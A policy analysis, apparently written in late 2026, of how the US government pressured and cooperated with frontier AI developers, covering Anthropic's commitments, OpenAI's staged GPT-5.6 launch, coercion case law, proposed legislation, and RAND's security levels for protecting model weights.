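Anthropic announced four commitments on 30 June. It said they reflected both existing work with the government and new proposals, but didn't specify which parts were new. The division in the table below is therefore partly inferred from what the company had done before.

| Commitment | Earlier practice | Apparently new | Closest term reported from Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
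| Access before release | Testing by government partners for nearly two years, including attacks on Fable 5's safeguards | Expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security; Anthropic staff assigned to work with the evaluators | Cooperation on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models |
| Sharing information about safeguards | Letting CAISI test filters; publishing reports on misuse | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse; replacement safeguards for testing; reports before publication; joining a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Reporting malicious activity; finding and fixing security risks |
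| Joint research | Joint research planned under the 2024 memorandum | Dedicated teams and a significant share of computing power for government testing and research | None |
| A common industry standard | Discussions with officials about the June order | Evaluations and tools for a shared voluntary standard | Cooperation on protocols, in part |

Lutnick's version comes from a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). By that account, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols and report malicious activity. His list overlaps a good deal with Anthropic's, but Anthropic also offered computing power and researchers, which Lutnick isn't reported to have mentioned. He spoke of reporting "any" malicious activity, at least in Sobhan's summary, while Anthropic promised to report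 significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, Anthropic's narrower promise could mean a few reports a month instead of thousands a day.

Lutnick also wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic's announcement didn't mention this. The company may have made the commitments willingly, and it had done some of this work for years, but the threat of renewed restrictions gave it a reason to keep them that it hadn't had in May.

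It is unclear whether the government also gained a say over when Anthropic releases a model. Anthropic promised to let officials test a model before broad release, but that promise does not let them block the release. However, Lutnick had written in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and he did not explain what he meant by "releases".

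Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to avoid another argument like the one over how serious the bypass was. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the scale turns out, because it had just lost its best product for 18 days over a jailbreak. But Amazon's role in the drafting is some protection against a scale that rates every jailbreak as minor.

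### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a different process. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to a source, officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI had been discussing the release with them since before Anthropic's shutdown.

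OpenAI announced the restricted launch on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The GPT‑5.6 models were Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Sol hadn't reached the critical level for cyber danger in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

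That doesn't contradict the officials' description, because a model can be close to Mythos and still fall short of OpenAI's highest level. The reason for limiting all three models is less clear, since OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. But all three had improved at hacking tasks, and officials may have wanted to test the whole family before any of the models were released.

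About 20 partners received the preview, and the government had individually approved their names, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

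*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports a third version, from OpenAI, in which the company would share customers' names and the government would give feedback. The three versions may describe the same emails. If OpenAI drops every customer that officials object to, the officials are in effect approving customers, whether or not they have the legal power to refuse one.

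Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No export control letter or other legal order to OpenAI has been reported, so the description is accurate in that no law required it to agree. But OpenAI clearly disliked the arrangement. It called the preview a "short-term step" and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It accepted the limit because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

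CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. A source confirmed to Axios on 7 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth", and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI made many changes during them. So the testing seems to have had some effect on the product, unlike a review that only delays a launch.

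### Later releases in 2026

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the process in the June order. He also expected the government to write more rules for releasing frontier models.

It is unclear how officials handled the later releases of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The August framework was secret, so a developer could have submitted a model, changed it at the government's request and launched it on schedule without the public knowing. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because Altman told OpenAI's staff and someone leaked it, a day before the company's announcement.

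## How much of the cooperation is owed to legal pressure?

The US government is known to have used its legal powers against only one frontier developer, Anthropic. Other developers have let officials test their models or have sold models to the Pentagon, and OpenAI held back a launch when officials asked. Legal pressure may have influenced them too, since an unused power can still affect a deal. Legal pressure probably explains much of what Anthropic promised in June 2026, part of OpenAI's decision to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and little of the early testing.

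### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

The classic study of unused legal power is about divorce. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) pointed out that probably fewer than one divorce in ten led to a contested court hearing. The other couples settled, but each spouse had some idea of what a judge would order if the talks failed, and had no reason to accept anything worse. If the law gave every mother custody, a father who wanted more time with his children would have to offer something for it, such as money. The law would then have given the mother a "bargaining chip" she could use without going to court.

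Mnookin and Kornhauser thought the outcome also depended on what each spouse wanted, how predictable the court was, how much a lawsuit would cost, and what tactics the spouses used. Cost can matter even when the law is clear. If a father stopped paying child support, the mother in most states had no right to block his visits in return, but she might do it anyway because it was faster and cheaper than suing him. Similarly, an official can use a sanction to pressure a company even if a court would eventually overturn it.

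*The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study based on interviews with a small sample of divorced people, called it an open question how much the law affects negotiations. Frontier developers have lawyers who follow the law closely, so it probably affects them more than it affects most divorcing couples. Still, officials having a power doesn't prove that it changed a particular deal.

Regulators sometimes use threats deliberately. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended the practice in fast-changing industries, where an agency knows too little to write a good rule. He found it much harder to justify in settled industries. He counted warning letters, speeches and private meetings as threats if they warned of possible action. At the July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler's remark about his export control bureau's "tools" came close to meeting that definition.

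One of Wu's examples was a 2004 speech in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The commission then investigated a small telephone company for allegedly blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to end the investigation and admitted nothing. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014), a critical reply to Wu, says courts later found repeatedly that the commission had no authority to make such rules.

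### What an unused threat is worth

A small calculation shows how this can work for an AI developer. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose officials ask the maker of Osprey, the hypothetical model, for a concession that would cost it an amount C. If the company agrees, it gains G from the deal, in revenue or useful testing, and ends up with G − C. If it refuses, there is a chance p that officials impose sanctions causing a loss L, so on average it loses pL. Agreeing is the better choice as long as:

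C ≤ G + pL

Suppose G, the company's gain from cooperating, is $10 million. Without any threat, the company accepts concessions costing up to $10 million. If refusing carries a 10 per cent chance of sanctions that would cost it $200 million, the limit rises to $10 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $30 million. Officials can then ask for three times as much, even though they would probably do nothing if the company refused.

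Officials may ask for much less than the limit. If the concession costs 8, Osprey's maker would have agreed without the threat. The threat matters only for concessions costing between 10 and 30. To show that a threat changed a deal, one must therefore show both that the threat existed and that the company gave up something it would otherwise have refused.

A legally weak threat can still work because courts take time. Suppose 120 of the 200 is harm before a court rules, such as customers who leave in the first months, and the other 80 is harm afterwards. If q is the chance that the court upholds the sanction, the limit becomes 10 + 0.1 × (120 + 80q). When the company is certain to win, q is zero and the limit is 22, so a threat with no legal basis keeps 60 per cent of its force. The limit would return to 10 only if a court suspended the sanction immediately.

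Anthropic's cases give some idea of how long the first period can last. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on 27 February, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked it four weeks later. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's measures meant for them. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

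The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation nearly seven months after it took effect. In April the judges had refused to suspend it, though they acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" in their order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A company that wants quick relief must make a "strong showing" that it will probably win, which is hard when the law is unsettled, as it often is with AI.

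The model leaves out several things that matter here:

- **Other companies are watching.** If OpenAI put its own risk at 1 per cent before the action against Anthropic and 10 per cent afterwards, its limit would rise from 12 to 30 without anyone threatening it.
- **A sanction on one company can help another.** A competitor that might win the excluded company's business has more to gain from agreeing.
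- **Agreeing has to remove the danger.** If officials might punish Osprey's maker either way, it has little reason to give in.
- **The cost of a concession isn't only financial.** Anthropic told the court that giving up its usage limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. It refused despite the likely losses.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

US law lets officials try to persuade a company but limits how far they may threaten it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered objectionable. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but in its notices it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited the distributor to see what he had done. The Supreme Court held that the distributor's compliance "was not voluntary".

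No law required the distributor to cooperate, so it acted voluntarily by the definition given at the start. The 1963 judges asked instead whether the distributor reasonably believed that officials would punish it for refusing. A developer's agreement could likewise be coerced in that sense even though no law requires it.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, which means an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute.

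To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must describe conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's legal authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether anyone mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive, but milder language can amount to a threat when the official has direct power over the company.

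The doctrine protects speech, so it gives a developer only limited help against pressure to share a model. Suppose an official hints to Osprey's maker that an export review would go more smoothly if the Pentagon had a copy of the weights. Most people would call that coercion, but the official isn't trying to silence anyone. The company would have to argue that releasing a model is a form of speech, which is doubtful, or that the official had exceeded the powers Congress granted.

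A company that has criticised the government publicly is better protected. To prove retaliation, it must show that the law protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin's order relied partly on timing. Officials hadn't raised the possibility of a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers, and they announced the punishment a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his refusal. A developer that refuses quietly may therefore have a weaker case than one that complains to reporters.

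Evidence of pressure is also hard to get. The minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting supported the NRA's case because they recorded that the gun issue had become a regulatory matter. A developer that has just signed an agreement has little reason to publish minutes like those, or to sue an agency it will soon need. Even the NRA eventually lost. The Supreme Court left open whether Vullo was immune from the suit, and an appeals court dismissed it in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

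### Four tests

No developer is known to have said that it signed an agreement because of a threat, so any judgement has to rest on circumstances, such as what happened to developers that refused, whether the terms changed after a threat, whether the sanction fit the concern that officials gave for it, and whether the developer could leave.

| Arrangement | Developers that refused | Terms after a threat | Fit between sanction and concern | Exit |
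|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI memoranda, 2024 | Others went without one, unpunished | No known threat | No sanction | Presumably free |
| o3 at Los Alamos, 2025 | None known | No known threat | No sanction | OpenAI can stop updates but can't switch off the copy |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Meta hadn't signed by late June; no known sanction | No known threat | No sanction | Unclear; texts unpublished |
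| Pentagon contracts for classified work, 2026 | Anthropic lost its contracts and received two designations | Anthropic kept its limits; unclear for competitors | Courts disagree | Legally possible, but risky |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | None | Smaller launch, agreed while Anthropic's models were restricted | No sanction on OpenAI | Over after 13 days |
| Anthropic's June 2026 commitments | Anthropic denied refusing anything | New safeguard and new promises | Partial | Commerce may restore the controls |
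| August 2026 framework | None known | Unclear | No sanction | Free on paper |

The testing agreements look the least coerced. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta went without one for well over a year after OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and officials aren't known to have punished any of them. But private pressure is hard to detect. The request to Meta became public only because four people spoke to a newspaper. Three of these companies also signed two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, so they had recently seen how a dispute with the government could hurt a company.

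Giving up a lot of control over a model isn't in itself a sign of pressure. OpenAI delivered a copy of o3's weights to Los Alamos in 2025, before any of the threats described here, and most developers are not known to have gone that far since.

The Pentagon's contracts are the hardest to judge. A developer that refused the department's terms was severely penalised, which is strong evidence of pressure on the others. But the threat didn't work on Anthropic, and xAI had reportedly accepted any lawful use before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. OpenAI obtained tighter language on surveillance after signing, so at least one term changed in a developer's favour. The Pentagon might have got much the same clause from most suppliers without the threat, because it is a very large customer with several to choose from. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

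The courts disagreed about whether the sanction fitted the concern. The record before Lin contained several facts awkward for the government. Anthropic's usage policy already contained the disputed limits when the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. After announcing the punishment, officials kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

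The last point has a reasonable answer. Government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). If nobody can check the product, the buyer has to trust the supplier, and the D.C. Circuit thought balancing such risks was the secretary's job. But this argument weakens the idea that the designation was a bargaining tool. The government told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. She took this to mean Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by accepting the clause. Hegseth had told the company the opposite in February, so his lawyers may have found a better justification afterwards.

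Anthropic's commitments of 30 June are the clearest case of legal pressure influencing cooperation, because the company negotiated them while export controls kept its best model off the market. The controls partly fitted the concern, since officials lifted them after Anthropic had dealt with the reported weakness in its filter. But Anthropic also promised computing power for government research and early access to future models, neither of which fixes that weakness. It might have offered some of this anyway. The rest looks like a concession made to get the controls lifted.

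GPT-5.6 falls somewhere in between. Nobody has reported a threat to OpenAI, but its executives told reporters that they couldn't explain how the White House approved customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI accepted the process on the grounds that a limited launch was the best path to a wide one. That reasoning makes most sense if it thought an immediate wide launch would have caused trouble, and it had seen an example of such trouble two weeks earlier.

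### Other reasons to cooperate

Testing began before any of these threats. OpenAI and Anthropic were under some legal pressure when they signed their agreements in August 2024, because President Biden's reporting order was still in force. But both companies kept working with CAISI after President Trump rescinded the order, which is probably the best evidence that they cooperated willingly.

The companies had good reasons to cooperate. Government scientists know things about nuclear and chemical weapons that a company can't learn by hiring experts or searching published sources. The testing also led to fixes in products such as ChatGPT Agent.

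Cooperation is also good for business. In 2025 the government cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work, and the General Services Administration agreed to make it available to all three branches. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was punished suggests that a dispute can also benefit a competitor.

Trust can grow from small exchanges. Mnookin and Kornhauser borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross, but only if the other does too. Neither wants to pay first. If they split their gifts into many small payments, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks much. A developer can likewise share one model for testing and see whether CAISI keeps its secrets before sharing the next. This works for hosted access, which the company can cut off, but much less well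 for a copy of the weights.

Developers may also support testing because they worry about their own models. Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* says that Anthropic told the administration on 7 April 2026 about Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for public release. The three new CAISI agreements followed within a month. A jump in what models could do would have made officials more eager to test and companies more willing to let them. But the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic only weeks earlier, so we can't tell from the dates how much of the cooperation came from alarm about Mythos and how much from fear of the government.

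These motives explain why a developer would let officials test a model. They explain less well why OpenAI let officials comment on its list of customers, or why Anthropic made its largest promises when it did. Pressure seems to have affected the terms of cooperation more than the decision to cooperate.

### The charge of informal licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argues that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, describes "a backdoor licensing regime" built from old legal powers. Roytburg and Nolan, who quote both, also report a concern that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another.

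The administration can point out that the June order disclaims any mandatory licence and that no law prevented OpenAI from launching on 26 June. It also had a serious reason to act, given the new models' hacking abilities, and both interventions in June ended within weeks.

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what a developer expects to happen if it launches without approval. An unlicensed taxi driver knows that driving is illegal, whereas OpenAI knew that launching was legal but could reasonably wonder whether an export letter would arrive that evening. If that fear was strong enough to stop a launch, the effect was close to that of a licensing requirement, but without published conditions. The comparison doesn't fit every release, since many models came out later in 2026 without any publicly known restriction.

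Wu's argument is the government's best defence of its actions in June. Officials had just learned of new dangers, they had no settled way to measure them, and a formal rule might have been out of date before it took effect. Brito would reply that an agency that lacks facts can gather them, and that the law already allows expedited rules in an emergency. He also thought threats let regulators use power without the restraint of predictable procedures. His closing example is a toy manufacturer that, by his account, went out of business because of a safety agency's threats.

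Wu's defence also weakened during 2026. By August the White House had written its framework and shown it to the largest companies, so it could no longer say it knew too little to write anything down. Ropes & Gray predicted that a voluntary process with broad participation would tend to become a standard that companies feel they have to meet. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can feel that pressure too, without knowing what the standard requires.

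### Would a statute do better?

Many critics want Congress to replace informal pressure with law. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem that officials used legally doubtful powers, not designed for frontier AI, without giving the company due process. Developers have also asked for rules. OpenAI published a proposal in June 2026, and eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP* (2026).

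In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training goes further than anything in the June order. Anthropic might still favor it because a statute could require officials to give reasons and let a company appeal. The company might also benefit if competitors had to meet standards that it already meets. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

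The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes it as the core of a 269-page draft the two had released seven weeks earlier. The draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, report accidents to CAISI and accept audits by private organisations that CAISI licenses. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute, so that auditors can keep up with the technology.

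Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill also wouldn't remove the legal pressure to share models, because an auditor's report on a company's safety framework doesn't give the NSA or CAISI the model itself. Officials would still want access, and would still have the same powers when they asked for it.

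A statute would have to address access directly. It could define which models the government may test, for how long, and what happens if a developer declines. It would also need to stop officials from using an export letter or a designation to obtain anything the statute doesn't authorize. Such a statute wouldn't necessarily reduce the expected loss from refusing. In the model, a fixed penalty of 20 for refusing produces the same limit of 30 as a 10 per cent chance of losing 200. But the company would know the penalty in advance and could challenge it without first losing its customers.

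Supporters of voluntary standards doubt that Congress can write good rules for a technology that changes so fast. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes that CAISI define the industry's best safety practices and raise the standard as those practices improve. Models that meet the standard would gain protection from some liability under state law. A company that declined to take part would forgo this protection but face no new federal penalty. How free that choice would be depends on how badly the company needs the protection and on where CAISI, a small office that would face heavy lobbying, sets the standard.

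The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal was fairly precise about overriding state laws, but much less so about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Anyone drafting a statute also faces this problem. If Congress leaves those parts out, officials will have to fill them in, and much of the present discretion will remain.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill. A bill limiting the president's powers would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, so developers will probably be negotiating under the existing powers for some time.

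## What security conditions do the arrangements carry?

Once a developer has shared a model, it relies on the agency to protect the model from theft. The public documents contain little about how agencies must do this. The June 2026 order calls for "appropriate" protection without defining it, the announcement of the CAISI agreements gives no security terms, and the White House has kept its more detailed framework secret. Researchers have published much more about what strong protection would require, and their work can be used to identify roughly where the arrangements might fall short.

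### The wording of the texts

Section 3(b)(ii) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, makes government access to covered frontier models subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property ...".

These subjects are sensible ones for the order to cover. If an NSA evaluator tests Osprey, the hypothetical model from earlier, a nondisclosure rule would stop her from describing it to a competitor. An intellectual-property rule might stop the agency from training its own model on Osprey's answers. An insider-risk rule could require background checks, or two people in the room whenever anyone handles the weights. But "appropriate" cybersecurity could mean anything from a locked room with no internet connection to an office laptop with a strong password. The order names no technical standard or inspector and sets no penalty for an agency that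 falls short.

The August framework was supposed to set the rules on all these subjects, according to Axios. The only security terms that have leaked are secure storage and detailed access logs. A log helps investigators find out who copied a file and may discourage an employee from copying one, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service that has already broken into the system.

NIST's May 2026 announcement contains no security terms, though it mentions two reasons for having them. Developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards, and evaluators from across government may take part, so security measures would have to cover more people and computers. The signed agreements may well include detailed security terms.

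Another risk, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An agency with early access to every developer's next model would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

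NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June, goes further than the order by giving agencies security work to do. It set a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October 2026, for three tasks:

- **Section 4(c)** tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. The government might share intelligence about attackers, help vet staff, or improve the security of data centres.
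- **Section 5(e)** orders a joint strategy and guidance that set baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies.
- **Section 5(f)** orders standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet their requirements.

No document from these tasks is known to have been published by early December. That is weak evidence that the agencies missed the deadline, because they only had to submit the guidance and testing methods to White House officials by then. The guidance is meant to be published later, the testing methods will be published only "where appropriate", and a partnership needn't produce a document at all.

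In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were systematically distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Section 4(c) of the memorandum mentions distillation, but the agencies aren't known to have issued the warning under it. Distillation is also a different problem from stealing a model's weights.

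The 5(e) guidance matters most for a model that an agency already holds, since it would apply to the agencies themselves. Section 4(c) mainly helps companies protect their own premises, and officials seem to think they need the help. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three developers had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether they all did. Theft was only one reason for the request, since the mathematics was alarming enough by itself. Still, officials might need to make such a drastic request less often if they trusted the companies' security.

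### RAND's five levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation that does a lot of work for the US military. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, its team interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. They collected the known ways of stealing weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and described five levels of security according to who should fail to get in:

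1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers working alone or in small groups.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The leading states' intelligence services, in their ordinary operations.
5. The same services in their top-priority operations.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in how badly the attacker wants the model. Level 4 is meant for most of an intelligence service's operations, which get only modest resources because the service runs so many. Level 5 is meant for a target to which the service will devote years and large sums, and even then it is intended only to have a plausible chance of stopping most attempts.

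Many of the measures rely on the weights being large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that it is hard to send out unnoticed. Most users never need the file itself, so RAND recommends that, starting at level 3, they use interfaces that return answers but make the weights hard to copy.

A limit on outgoing data is a good example. Suppose a thousand analysts each receive an answer of about a thousand words, or 6 kilobytes, every minute. Together they need 100 kilobytes per second. If the hardware can't send data any faster than that, a thief using the whole connection would need about 116 days to extract a terabyte. Osprey would stop answering the analysts during the theft, and they would complain long before it finished.

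The limit doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a drive, so the upper levels also require guarded buildings and close vetting of staff. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND team, lists work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* adds the supply chain, since a state might tamper with a chip before the data centre buys it. Much of this can't be added quickly, because a suitable building or a trustworthy batch of chips may take years to obtain.

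RAND has since turned the top level into a design for data centers that run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes strictly separated systems and "data diodes", devices that let data through in only one direction. It also calls for mathematical proof that the rules for passing data between the systems work as intended.

Another follow-up, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies a similar five-level scheme to the techniques behind a model and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. Techniques are harder to guard than weights because someone can reveal one in a short conversation. An evaluator who works closely with a developer's engineers may learn them without handling the weights, and an order about file storage wouldn't cover that.

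The government is also writing standards. NIST has released a draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for level 3, extra requirements for level 5, and a CAISI framework for data-centre security. These are drafts and proposals, and none is known to be a condition of any sharing agreement.

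The developers' own security is probably well below the top of RAND's scale. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* quotes Google's description of Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, as aligned with RAND's level 2. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. Neither rating comes from a thorough outside inspection. But if they are about right, a capable state could probably steal a leading model from its developer, however well the government protects its own copy.

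### Does a classified network meet the levels?

The Pentagon grades its cloud environments by how sensitive the government's data is, whereas RAND grades defences by how strong an attacker they can resist. A classified network is built to protect secrets from foreign spies, so its cleared staff, guarded buildings and isolation from the internet already provide much of what RAND's upper levels require. It may also have shielding against emanations, faint signals from computers that a nearby spy can sometimes turn back into data. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that ordinary data-centre standards rarely require enough such protection outside classified settings.

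The same report found gaps that physical barriers and security clearances don't close. It examined the most widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that federal agencies use as the basis for their own rules. None was designed for training AI, and they don't clearly treat weights as critical data. Conventional security tools also monitor traffic entering and leaving a building, but AI chips mostly exchange huge amounts of data with one another, and there may be nowhere to inspect it. The chips and their built-in software come from a few suppliers, so even a large buyer has little power to demand changes.

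The Foundation studied single-owner data centres that train models. A classified cloud region that runs Osprey without training it has less internal traffic and no half-trained copies, so some of these gaps are smaller there, but its servers still hold the full weights.

Insiders are the other weakness. Edward Snowden had a valid clearance when he copied a vast number of NSA documents in 2013. A few years later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and North Korean hackers used one to spread WannaCry, the malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. A stolen model that can write new hacking tools could do more harm, but its file would be much larger, so defenders would have a better chance of noticing the theft.

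An agency also might not put a model on a classified network. A commercial model contains no government secrets until somebody trains it on them, so the secrecy rules alone don't require more than an ordinary system. At Los Alamos, o3 apparently spent its first three months outside the classified network. The official who authorises a system has to weigh the danger to the agency's data and missions, and may give little thought to what the developer would lose.

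A well-run classified environment probably comes close to level 4 for buildings and staff. To approach level 5, it would need different hardware and far fewer people and programs with access to the weights. Neither the Pentagon nor RAND is known to have published a comparison.

A second copy adds to the risk of theft even if the agency guards it better than the developer guards the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of theft is 10 per cent at Osprey's developer and 2 per cent at the agency. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or 11.8 per cent. The agency's copy adds only 1.8 percentage points, so most of the risk still comes from the developer's. If the agency's risk were also 10 per cent, the total would be 19 per cent.

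### Four routes compared

Agencies get models by four main routes, and each exposes the developer to different risks.

| Route | What leaves the developer | Who administers it | Main ways to steal or misuse it | Known conditions | Unknown conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted testing | Answers only | Developer or its cloud provider | Stolen password; distillation; leaked test results | "Appropriate" protection under the June order for covered models; access logs, reportedly | Who gets accounts; whether an agency must report a breach |
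| Reduced-safeguard testing | Answers with few refusals; possibly weights | Developer if hosted; the evaluators if they hold a copy | Stolen password yields working attack tools; the model attacks outside systems | CAISI agreements support testing in classified environments | Whether evaluators hold copies; internet access; deletion afterwards |
| Vendor-run classified cloud | Weights, to a cloud provider's isolated region | Provider, with cleared developer staff in OpenAI's case | Insider at the provider; tampered update; misuse by authorised users | Accredited network; for OpenAI, cloud-only use and its own filters | Who holds the encryption keys; which logs the developer sees |
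| Weights on a government machine | A full copy of the weights | The agency or its laboratory | Insider copies the file; agency retrains it; developer can't revoke it | At Los Alamos, armed delivery, review of uses and cleared OpenAI advisers | Encryption; number of copies; what happens to an old model |

The third and fourth routes could expose the model weights themselves, but the known incidents have involved hosted access. In July 2025, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. It isn't clear whether xAI had issued that access for government work. In April 2026, according to Attack Surface AI, unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch.

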